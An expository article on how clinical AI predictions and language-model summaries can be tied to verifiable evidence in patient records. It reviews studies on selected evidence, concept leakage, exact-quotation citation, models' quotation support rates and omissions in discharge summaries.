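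Evidence can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, because records contain repeated information. Suppose a predictor gives a high risk whenever any heart rate is above 110, and a patient has readings of 112 and 118. The 118 is sufficient for the high risk, but removing it changes nothing because the 112 has the same effect. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the same difficulty for its own removal test when the outcome depends on "A or D". In intensive care, one hour usually resembles the next, so low comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the selected hours barely changes the prediction, doesn't prove that the model ignored them. It does mean that a clinician who finds an error in one of those hours can't assume that the prediction would change.

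Both tests have a technical weakness. The researchers trained the predictor with all 24 hours present and then froze it. To test five units, the software replaces the other hours with zeros, which gives the predictor an input unlike any it was trained on. Jethani and colleagues warn that a model's output on such inputs can be unpredictable.

### The search starts from a decision already made

According to Nnamdi and colleagues, separating the selector from the predictor ensures that the model cannot use information it has not selected. But the first step of the search runs the model on all the data. If the risk shown on screen comes from that run, the unselected units affected it, and the selected evidence is a post-hoc explanation, though one tested on the actual model.

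A hospital could instead show the risk calculated from the selected units. The choice of units would still depend on the full-data decision, because *C* favors evidence that supports that decision. With a limit of one unit, *C* alone is essentially the rule that Puli and colleagues use to illustrate "prediction-based encoding". Two patients with nearly identical records and risks of 51% and 49% could get opposite evidence, with alarming hours listed for the first and reassuring hours for the second. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that methods tied to the predicted answer hide features that support other answers, which makes the prediction look more certain than it is.

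This also affects how to interpret the AUROC of 0.800. When the software ranked units by the selector's scores alone, without using the full-data decision to guide the choice, five units gave an AUROC of 0.774 and an average error of 0.081. Part of the search's performance with five units therefore comes from having consulted all the units. Tree-of-Evidence still avoids the arbitrary code in the heart-rate example, because its predictor was already fixed and could not learn one.

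Both predictors always receive findings from the latest chest X-ray and measurements from the latest electrocardiogram (ECG), whatever the search selects, and the search never lists them as evidence. Nnamdi and colleagues regard them as background about the patient, but an X-ray taken that morning may show a new problem. These two inputs probably contribute little in these data, since the predictor for radiology passages also receives them and reaches an AUROC of only 0.559 without the measurements. Still, a screen that lists five units as the basis for a prediction should also list these two.

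### What the search revealed about individual patients

For one patient, labelled A, the search stopped after a single hour of measurements. The paper describes that hour as showing "acute instability", although the model predicted only a 0.05% risk of death. A whole hour of measurements is easy to misinterpret because it doesn't show which measurement mattered or whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

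Patient B had a predicted risk of 86.1%. After eight hours of measurements, the search added a radiology passage about fluid in the lungs, and the sufficiency score fell from 0.840 to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues treat the change as noise and value the passage as clinical context. A reader would probably take the passage as the main reason for the high risk, even though adding it did not support the prediction.

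The numerical model predicted a low risk for Patient 5, who died. A separate language model, using the same 24 hours of data, predicted a high risk and cited a persistently low coma score of 8 to 10. According to Nnamdi and colleagues, the numerical model had relied on stable oxygen levels and had not used the coma score. If a hospital had used the language model to explain the numerical model's output, the explanation would have been medically sound but wrong about how the prediction was calculated. The list of selected hours cannot by itself show whether the numerical model used the coma score, since each hour contains all the measurements. Changing the coma score and running the model again would test this directly.

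Nnamdi and colleagues also suggest using the search as a warning sign. They counted how often it ran out of steps when the model predicted death (eICU is a collection of records from 208 American hospitals):

| Predictions of death | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (true positives) | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| Wrong (false positives) | 7.3% | 30.2% |

On MIMIC-IV, flagging these cases would catch about three in ten false alarms, but would also cast doubt on one in fourteen correct warnings. However, the flag may mostly repeat the predicted risk. The search appears to need 90% confidence in the original prediction before it can stop, which is hard to reach for a patient like B, whose full-data risk is 86.1%. False positives generally have lower predicted risks than true positives, so the search would run out of steps on them more often for this reason alone. Nnamdi and colleagues don't compare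 the flag with a simple cut-off on the risk.

### Adding up one score per piece of evidence

An additive model avoids the search because each unit's effect is part of the calculation. McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, built one that estimates the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) from the notes in MIMIC-III. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, goes through each note with a list of questions, such as whether the patient has pneumonia or a fever. If it answers yes, a second prompt asks for the evidence, and the model writes a short snippet. A smaller language model, ClinicalBERT, then processes each snippet separately. The risk of diagnosis *i* from *E* snippets is

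risk*ᵢ* = σ( *bᵢ* + (1/*E*) Σ*ⱼ* *sᵢⱼ* )

where *sᵢⱼ* is the score of snippet *j* for that diagnosis and *bᵢ* is set so that a patient with no evidence gets the average risk in the training data. As before, σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, which makes *bᵢ* equal to −1.39, and a patient has three snippets with invented scores:

| Snippet | Score | Risk from this snippet alone |
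|---|---|---|
| New shadowing on chest X-ray | +2.4 | 73% |
| Fever since yesterday | +0.9 | 38% |
| No cough | −0.3 | 16% |

The average score is 1.0, so the risk is σ(−1.39 + 1.0), or 40%. Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation, and no snippet can have an effect that the table leaves out.

Additive models usually sum the scores, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging them worked better because patients have different numbers of snippets. With an average, a snippet that the screen shows as raising the risk can actually lower it. For example, if a fourth snippet, "former smoker", scores +0.5, it gives a risk of 29% by itself, above the baseline of 20%, so the screen shows it as raising the risk. But it pulls the average down to 0.875, and the patient's risk falls from 40% to 37%. Copied notes can also change the prediction. If the X-ray finding appeared in two more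 notes and each copy got the same score, the risk would rise to 54% without any new observation.

Adding separate scores also rules out interactions between inputs. In the earlier example, low pressure and high lactate reinforced each other, and the risk with both was 30%. A sum of scores that matched the baseline and the risk from each input alone would give only 22%. Despite this restriction, the additive model of McInerney and colleagues performed about as well in their tests as black-box models that received the same text.

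Four clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed snippets for 24 patients. They rated 37.8% of the snippets from the full system as useful or very useful, compared with 25.6% when the system used raw sentences from the notes and 24.2% when it ranked snippets by the language model's confidence instead of by their scores. However, predictions were usually more accurate with raw text. The sample is small, and clinicians changed their assessment of a patient only seven times. In two of those cases, they raised their estimate of the likelihood of a condition that later appeared in the record.

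The formula guarantees how the snippets combine but not that they are true, and a made-up snippet gets a score like any other. Of 108 snippets written by the language model, 42 did more than copy the note, and a clinician judged 5 of those to be wholly or partly made up. One of the five reported a bleeding lesion in the colon, although the note said the patient no longer had it. Clinicians had already rated three of the five as useful.

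Some snippets also contain the answer. In one case that changed a clinician's mind, the snippet described an irregular heart rhythm and ended "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The prompt had asked why the patient was at risk, so the last sentence may well be the language model's own conclusion. The predictor also receives the question that produced each snippet, and a snippet exists only if the language model answered yes. A snippet under the heading "pneumonia" therefore gives the predictor the language model's judgment as well as a finding, much as a selector's choice does.

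### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, a first network turns the patient's data into scores for named concepts, such as "low blood pressure" and "poor oxygen supply to the tissues". A second network computes the risk from those scores. The main attraction is that people can change the scores themselves. A clinician who knows that a low reading came from a faulty sensor can set "low blood pressure" to 0 and see how the risk changes.

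A concept score can contain information about something other than the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first network gives "low blood pressure" a score of 0.91 when lactate is normal and 0.98 when it is high. Both scores mean that the concept is present, so the network's accuracy on the concept is perfect. But the second network can infer the lactate level from the difference in scores, while a clinician sees only "low blood pressure: yes". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

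Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉᵢ* the model's representation of it, and *Y* the outcome:

- Task leakage means that the representation reveals more about the outcome than the true concept does, or *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*).
- Inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about another concept than the true value does, or *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*).

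Some designs also add a side channel, which lets the second network use parts of the input directly, as Tree-of-Evidence does with X-rays and ECGs. Leakage measures can miss this direct use of the input. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept model had a task leakage of 0.052, and a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers had 0.098. ECBM had only 0.002, because it predicts from the image and hardly needs its concepts.

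The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second network receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an improvised way of limiting the information that gets through. Another remedy is to train the two networks independently, so that the second never adapts to hidden signals from the first.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model that must identify reptiles without a concept for "scales" will do badly unless it gets the missing information another way. With suitable training, a model with leakage can still respond correctly when people change its concepts. This is a reasonable case for tolerating leakage when accuracy matters most. But it doesn't help someone who needs to know that the prediction used only the evidence shown.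 A correct response to a changed concept shows that the model used that concept, but the model may have used other information too.

Leakage cannot arise if fixed rules compute the concepts. A condition such as "minimum MAP is at most 65" is either true or false, so its value has no decimals that could encode another measurement, such as lactate. A sum over such conditions would guarantee location, recomputation and use together, provided the rules handle missing readings properly. The loss of accuracy may be modest. Nnamdi and colleagues tested a model with 24 yes-or-no concepts based on established clinical scores. Its AUROC was lower than that of Tree-of-Evidence with five units (0.775 compared with 0.800), but its AUPRC was higher (0.349 compared with 0.310).

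## Can a model that writes freely be held to exact quotations?

Fixed rules work for measurements, but much of a patient's record is prose, and no rule turns every sentence a nurse might write into a condition like "minimum MAP is at most 65". A language model can read that prose and write about it. Developers can tie its statements to the record by requiring it to cite exact passages or stored values, and software can enforce this in several ways.

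| Method | What the model writes | What the software makes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation check | A claim and a quotation | The quoted words occur in the source |
| Position finding | A claim and a quotation | The claim leads to a definite place in the source with the same or very similar words |
| Symbolic reference | A sentence containing the names of data fields | Each value shown is the one stored in the named field |
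| Restricted decoding | A copy of the source with tags around chosen passages | Each passage is exact and its position is known |

All four methods address the location check. Symbolic references also address recomputation, because the software can fill in the same sentence again from the stored data. None of the four shows that the cited source supports the claim, and most current models fail on that far more often than they misquote.

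### Checking a quotation and finding its place

In the simplest version, the model writes a claim and copies a supporting passage, and a program searches the source for that passage. If the passage isn't there, the program rejects it. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, used a strict form of this check that ignores spacing differences and strips any quotation marks around the passage, but requires every other character to match.

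A reader also needs to know where the passage is. Asking the language model for a position, such as "characters 2,310 to 2,352", works badly because models miscount and sometimes invent positions. The news summariser built by Guan never asks for one. The model copies the words, and a matching program works out the position in three steps:

1. It looks for the exact quotation in the document.
2. If that fails, it evens out capital letters, spacing and punctuation, compares the quotation with every stretch of the document, and takes the most similar stretch, provided the similarity is at least 0.85.
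3. It converts the position from characters to tokens, the word pieces that language models work with.

The similarity measure counts the characters that one text would have to gain or lose to become the other:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (total characters in both texts)

In a sample of 1,000 groups of news articles, the exact search found 88% of the quotations and the similarity search found another 9%. The program found no match for the remaining 3% and dropped the claims that relied on them. With a weaker open model, it found about 90% of the quotations, down from 97%.

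Tolerating small differences between a quotation and its source makes sense for news but would be dangerous in a medical record. Suppose a note reads "Patient reports no chest pain at rest" and the model copies it as "Patient reports chest pain at rest". The texts have 37 and 34 characters and differ by three, so their similarity is 1 − 3/71, or about 0.96, and the program would accept the quotation. Guan's system stores the quotation's position in the source, so a reader would see the "no" if the screen printed the source's words rather than the model's version.

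The program also matched 4% of quotations to the wrong occurrence of the same words, and copied text could make the rate much higher in hospital notes. If the model also had to name the note it was quoting, the program would need to search only that note, though the same words can appear more than once in a note.

Guan also tried writing the summary first and looking for sources afterwards. Citation precision was only a little lower, at 79% compared with 84%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation.

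### Letting software fill in the values

For measurements, the model doesn't need to copy anything. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, have it write the name of a data field wherever a value should go. For the invented patient, the model might write:

`Lactate was {{ lactate.last }} mmol/L, up from {{ lactate.first }}.`

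The software then produces "Lactate was 2.6 mmol/L, up from 1.8." The model cannot mistype these values because it doesn't write them itself. A reader can hover over the 2.6 to see which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of the three heart rates divided by three, and leave the arithmetic to the software.

Matching numbers to their sources after the text is written is less accurate than having the model reference the sources as it writes. On 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the model's references pointed to the right field. A program that searched the finished text for values from the data and linked each one to a matching field was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields contain the same number. Intensive-care records have the same problem, since a value of 112 could be a heart rate, a systolic pressure or a blood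 glucose level.

The model still writes the words around the value, and these can be wrong. If a patient's lactate has risen to 2.6, the model could write "Lactate has improved to 2.6", and both the number and its link would be correct. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The model may also refer to a field that doesn't exist, and the software then prints "undefined". This happened in up to 4% of outputs in their main tests, but readers can at least see the error.

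Writing in this form made a weaker model's answers worse. On 32 questions about companies, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94% of the time when it wrote normally and 66% when it used references. GPT-4 lost only a few points. Both models are now several generations old. In a separate test, 60 people checked game summaries about 20% faster with the links than without them, but were no better at finding errors.

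Because clinical notes have no fields to refer to, the nearest equivalent is to number the sentences of a note, let the model cite the numbers, and have the software print the full sentences. Systems cite numbered sentences this way in ArchEHR-QA, a research competition on answering patients' questions from their own hospital notes.

### Restricting which words the model can write

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software chooses among those with high scores. Copying a long passage therefore takes a series of separate choices, any of which can introduce an error.

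*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports two typical errors in models' copying. The model may replace a correct token with a plausible one partway through a passage, or it may copy past the point where it should have stopped. When a model copies correctly, the right token usually scores far higher than the alternatives, and errors cluster where the gap is small. The paper's program, CopyGen, adjusts the scores in those close cases. It raised the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the unaided models, but adjusting scores only makes errors less likely and does not rule them out.

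Restricting the model's output can rule out inexact quotations. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, have the model reproduce the whole source text and place tags around the passages it wants to mark. At each step, the software allows only tokens that continue the source exactly or form a valid tag, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The model cannot finish until it has copied everything. Any reasoning before the answer is unrestricted.

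The amount of text the model has copied before it opens a tag gives the position of the tagged passage. If a note mentions chest pain three times, the tag shows which mention the model marked, whereas a search for "chest pain" would find all three.

The guarantee held in all but 56 of 255,312 runs. In those 56, the model ran out of space or never finished its reasoning, and so marked nothing. When the model had the same instructions but no restriction, it changed the source text somewhere in 34.6% of outputs. A third method asked the model for a list of passages, each with a few words of context, and 8.5% of those passages could not be found in the source, compared with 22.4% on legal texts.

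Yet the list method was more accurate on average on four of the six data sets, despite losing passages. The restricted model tended to mark too much text. On the legal questions, its passages were about 138 characters long, compared with 63 for the correct answers. Štulc and Drchal say the remaining errors concern which passages the model chooses.

A hospital cannot use this method with a commercial model that returns only text, because the software needs the token scores. The model also has to write out the entire source. On legal passages typically under 600 characters, the method used 3.6 times as many tokens as the list method when the models did not reason first, and a hospital record can be hundreds of times longer. None of the six data sets was clinical.

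### An exact quotation about the wrong person

Suppose the invented patient's record also contains this note:

> Family history. Mother: type 2 diabetes; sepsis following urinary infection, 2019. Father: well.

A model can quote a note exactly and still make a false claim. Suppose a patient's mother had sepsis, and the patient's note refers to it with the words "sepsis following urinary infection, 2019". A language model quotes those words but writes "The patient had sepsis after a urinary infection in 2019". A quotation check accepts the quotation because every character of it is in the note. Position finding leads to the correct line, and restricted decoding would have let the model mark the same words.

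A second language model checking whether the quotation supports the claim could easily miss the mistake if it receives only those two texts. The quotation includes the illness, the cause and the year but not who was ill, and anyone reading a patient's record will assume it was the patient.

Software can reduce this risk by extending every quotation to the full sentence, which here begins with "Mother". If the note instead had a heading "Family history" followed by a line that read only "Sepsis following urinary infection, 2019", the software would also have to show the heading. A short quotation can omit a date as easily as a negation. "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe" is an exact quotation even if the note says "treated in March for pneumonia in the right lower lobe".

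### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often current models link a claim to an exact quotation that fully supports it. They used four American clinical guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a request for a fact, a question about a specific patient, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient.

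For each question, all fourteen models received the same guideline sections, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a section identifier and a short exact quotation. The evaluation then took four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a checkable clinical claim.
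2. Software checks whether a citation covers the claim. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software searches the cited section for the quotation. It tolerates differences in capitals and formatting, and gaps that the model marks with an ellipsis.
4. A language model, which the paper calls the judge, receives the question, the claim and the exact quotations. It decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

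The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column also includes claims for which a further search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported | After further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
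| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
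| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Many claims from the three lowest-ranked models fail before anyone checks whether the sources support them. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so a reader cannot tell which citation belongs to which claim. The search did not find 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations.

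The other eleven models can quote the guideline. Claude Opus 5 matched it character for character in 99.5% of quotations, and GPT-5.4 did so in 94.3%. A hospital could therefore insist on exact matches and lose few quotations. It should at least reject quotations that contain an ellipsis, because "Patient reports … chest pain at rest" would pass the third step even if the missing word were "no". Such quotations were rare, at about 2% or less for every model except GPT-4.1 mini.

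### What the quotations leave out

Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that had an exact quotation but fell short of full support without being contradicted. Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim adds a point that the quotation doesn't mention | 347 |
| Strength inflation | "May consider" becomes "should" | 40 |
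| Scope inflation | Advice for one group becomes advice for everybody | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | 5 |

In one case, the model wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy. The supporting quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. The advice may be good, but a reader cannot confirm the timing from the quotation alone.

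The less frequent types of error may matter more. A missing detail is often easy to spot, but a busy reader could easily miss a change from "may consider" to "should", because the topic, drug and dose stay the same.

Sentence length explains some of the difference in support between models, because each extra detail needs its own evidence. Just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even among claims of under 25 words, only 59% of Claude Opus 5's had full support, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

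The instructions, which asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", also contributed. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotations became about a quarter longer on average. The published 37.1% is also the lowest of three runs with the original instructions; the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Models do quote passages that don't fully support their claims, but how often they do so depends a good deal on how developers word the request.

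### Finding the missing evidence

Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had already received. When a claim was partly supported but included an unsupported addition, the researchers gave a language model the question, the claim and those sections, and told it to copy passages that together support the whole claim. Software then checked that the copies were exact. This recovered 316 of 345 such claims for Claude Opus 5 and raised its total from 37.1% to 85.1%.

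A hospital could build the same step into its own system and attach the extra passages before anyone reads the answer. But the 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, because the software rechecked only the wording of the new passages. The language model that searched for them judged whether they support the claim.

That model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, chose the guideline sections, picked out the claims, judged their support and searched for missing evidence. It was also one of the fourteen models under test. To check its judgements of support, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing its labels, and they agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" labels. Of the 30 claims it had labelled partly supported, one author rated 4 as fully supported and the other rated 5, so any errors in the model's judgements are probably on the strict side.

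Other judges gave different support rates but a similar pattern. Among claims with an exact quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash found full support for 76.9% of GPT-5.4's and 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's, while Grok 4.3 found it for 64.1% and 29.6%. Anyone who quotes a support rate should therefore name the judge as well as the model.

The study tested guidelines, which are probably easier to quote than patient records because editors write them in complete sentences and seldom repeat a paragraph with a different date. Every question also had an answer in the guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues call this close to a best case. None of the questions asked for a risk estimate from a prediction model. A quotation from the record can support "blood pressure fell overnight" but not "the risk is 30%", because that number comes from the prediction model.

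### Quotations from other clinical text

Windisch and colleagues tested a simpler task on 200 published abstracts of cancer trials. Three models classified each trial by whether it accepted patients whose cancer had spread, patients whose cancer had not, both groups or neither, with a further option for unclear abstracts. Each model did this with and without having to supply an exact quotation, three times per abstract.

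| Model | Accuracy without and with a quotation | Runs with an exact quotation | Quotations judged to support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5%, 77.5% | 83.3% | 74% to 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0%, 91.0% | 91.2% | 48% to 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5%, 72.5% | 91.2% | 67% to 74% |

The ranges come from using each of the three models as the judge. Requiring a quotation significantly reduced accuracy only for Claude Opus 4.5, though all three models gave slightly fewer usable answers when they had to quote.

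Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model but gave the worst evidence. It may have answered more often when the abstract contained little evidence, since it called only 2% of abstracts unclear, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2. This can explain only part of the difference, because even with the most lenient judge, about 55% of all its runs had a supporting quotation, while at least 62% of GPT-5.2's did. A model can evidently answer correctly while quoting a passage that doesn't establish the answer, which again raises the question of whether the passage influenced the answer.

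The task makes it difficult for a quotation to fully support an answer. To show that a trial accepted only patients whose cancer had spread, a quotation has to rule out patients with earlier-stage cancer, and a phrase such as "patients with metastatic disease" doesn't. The human annotators' initial disagreements usually arose because the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease while the full article also allowed earlier stages. In such cases, an exact quotation from the abstract can lead to the wrong answer.

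Checking for support is still useful as a filter. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers whose quotation a judge accepted, Claude Opus 4.5's average F1 score across the four possible answers rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. (F1 combines precision and recall.) A hospital could accept those answers automatically and have a person review the rest, which would be roughly a quarter to a third of this model's quoted answers.

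These were abstracts rather than patient records. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks facts in text that a language model has already written about a patient against that patient's electronic record. This kind of check doesn't have to rely on the passage the model quoted. In the example of the mother's sepsis, it could search the whole record for any sign that the patient had been ill in 2019, and finding none would be a reason to doubt the claim.

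## What can still be wrong when every statement traces to the record?

Checking a claim against the whole record, as VeriFact does, can catch a language model's misreading of a note, but it cannot catch a false entry. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, and the invented patient's lactate of 2.6 belongs to somebody else. The statement "Maximum lactate is higher than 2.0" still traces to a stored entry that supports its wording, a fixed rule still produces it, and the predictor still uses it, even though the patient's real lactate may be normal.

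### When the record is wrong

Steinkamp and colleagues searched clinical notes and found that about half the text repeated earlier text. A program that looks for supporting passages could therefore find the same mistaken diagnosis in six notes, and the diagnosis would look well supported even if five of the six authors had only copied it from the first.

Doctors also write things that the rest of the record does not support. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies. But according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a news report on the study, the doctors' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of those statements may have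 been true, since a doctor can know something that nobody wrote down. Either way, if a system later cites one of them, the reader can trace it to the summary but will find no source for it elsewhere in the record.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested whether language models detect false advice in a note (*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). Two physicians added one made-up recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. One altered note advised drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The researchers then asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

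*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study, reports that models given a plainly worded prompt accepted the false advice in nearly half of cases. It says the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The models were much better at rejecting health myths from social media. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, did worst. They accepted more than 45% of the false content on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. This difference matters to a hospital that runs a small open model on its own computers to keep control.

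The experiment measured whether models spotted a false statement when asked to look for one. A model summarising a record is not normally asked to do this, and its task includes repeating the discharge advice. "The patient should drink cold milk", with a link to the note, would correctly summarise a bad note and meet Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution. Some of the other inserted advice, such as dissolving a laxative in hot water, is less dangerous than the milk and harder to recognise as false.

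### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is no sentence to check. The best evidence on how often omissions happen comes from a 2025 pilot at a 24-bed Stanford hospital unit. Each morning, a system called MedAgentBrief emailed each doctor a draft summary of every patient's stay. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the language model wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, and added citations to reduce hallucinations.

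Over ten weeks the system covered 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 57% of them. They also gave feedback on 100 summaries:

| Problem reported | Share of rated summaries |
|---|---|
| Omission | 25% |
| Inaccuracy | 20% |
| Hallucination | 2% |

The pilot had no version without citations, so it cannot show that the citations kept hallucinations rare. Most of the omissions were minor, and doctors rated 88 of the 100 summaries as having no potential for harm. The researchers, quoted by TechTarget, said the missing information included plans for stable long-term conditions, but also signs that the doctors were unsure of a diagnosis or were considering others. If a note reads "pneumonia, though heart failure is possible", a summary that mentions only pneumonia can cite the note correctly and still give a false impression of certainty.

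Only one summary was rated likely to cause moderate harm, and every statement described in it was true. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that it correctly recorded a change from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an infection, because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume that the tablets continued the treatment. (Two independent reviewers later concluded that the summary posed no risk.)

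The 25% figure may be too low, because doctors can report an omission only if they know what is missing. One Stanford doctor found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before discharge, but she would be least likely to notice omissions in those patients' drafts.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 147 comments from 10 physicians also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

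A summary can also omit something because the software never gave it to the language model. The medical-records company Epic sells a tool that summarises a patient's notes. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah says the tool's input is limited to 24,000 characters or 30 notes. One long discharge summary could nearly fill 24,000 characters, which is roughly 4,000 words. Unless the doctor picks the notes, the tool uses recent ones, so a bleeding ulcer from three years ago could be missing from a summary in which every sentence has a correct link. Showing the reader which notes the model received, and how many it did not, would at least make the gap visible.

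### True facts for opposite predictions

Selection can mislead even when the software had everything. These statements about the invented patient are all true, and software could produce each of them from the eight readings by a fixed rule:

| Shown with a risk of 45% | Shown with a risk of 8% |
|---|---|
| Heart rate rose from 104 to 118 | Heart rate stayed below 120 |
| Lowest MAP was 64 | Latest MAP was 66, up from 64 |
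| Lactate rose from 1.8 to 2.6 | Lactate stayed below 3 |

A clinician who saw only the left column would probably find 45% reasonable, and one who saw only the right column could accept 8%.

Both columns could also be faithful explanations. Suppose two predictors start at 20%. One adds 8, 7 and 10 points for the statements on the left, and the other subtracts 3, 5 and 4 points for those on the right. Each set of statements determines its predictor's risk exactly, so each column passes the checks of location, recomputation, support and use. Each fails only the completeness check, because it leaves out facts that would change how a clinician reads it.

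Printing both columns would fix that, but the clinician still wouldn't know whether the risk is 45% or 8%. Finding out requires following many patients with similar readings and counting how many have the outcome.

Selected evidence can mislead even when nobody intends it to. The search in Tree-of-Evidence favours units that agree with a decision the model has already made, and any system that shows the "top reasons" for a risk does something similar. Always displaying the same measurements would help here too, as would showing the strongest evidence against the prediction beside the evidence for it.

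### Habits of documentation and care

A predictor can also learn how staff write and work instead of how ill the patient is. Knowing that someone ordered a test helps predict illness, even without the result, and templates, headings and stock phrases can too. A model that relies on these patterns may predict well in one hospital, then fail when the hospital changes its forms.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, try to remove such habits from inside the model. Their method, CAST, reads an intensive-care patient's discharge note and predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital. It works in four steps:

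1. A language model turns each word piece of the note into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild these lists from a dictionary of 8,192 features, using about 64 for each word piece. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as kidney failure or a line break.
2. Another language model receives the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and decides what the feature represents. It does this three times per feature.
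3. If all three runs label a feature as formatting, or as a placeholder that replaced private details, and as unrelated to mortality, the software subtracts it.
4. The researchers train the later layers of the first model on the corrected numbers.

If *h* is the list of numbers for one word piece, *zⱼ* the strength of feature *j* and *dⱼ* the direction in which that feature moves the list, the corrected list is

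*h*′ = *h* − Σ*ⱼ* *zⱼdⱼ*

where the sum covers only the features labelled as artefacts. The rest of *h* passes through unchanged, including anything the dictionary failed to capture.

The table shows one of the paper's main comparisons. The calibration gap is the average difference between the predicted risks and the share of patients who died.

| Training | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
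| Ordinary | 0.832 | 0.231 | 22.5 points |
| Artefacts deleted from the text first | 0.855 | 0.245 | 29.5 points |
| CAST | 0.858 | 0.246 | 21.5 points |

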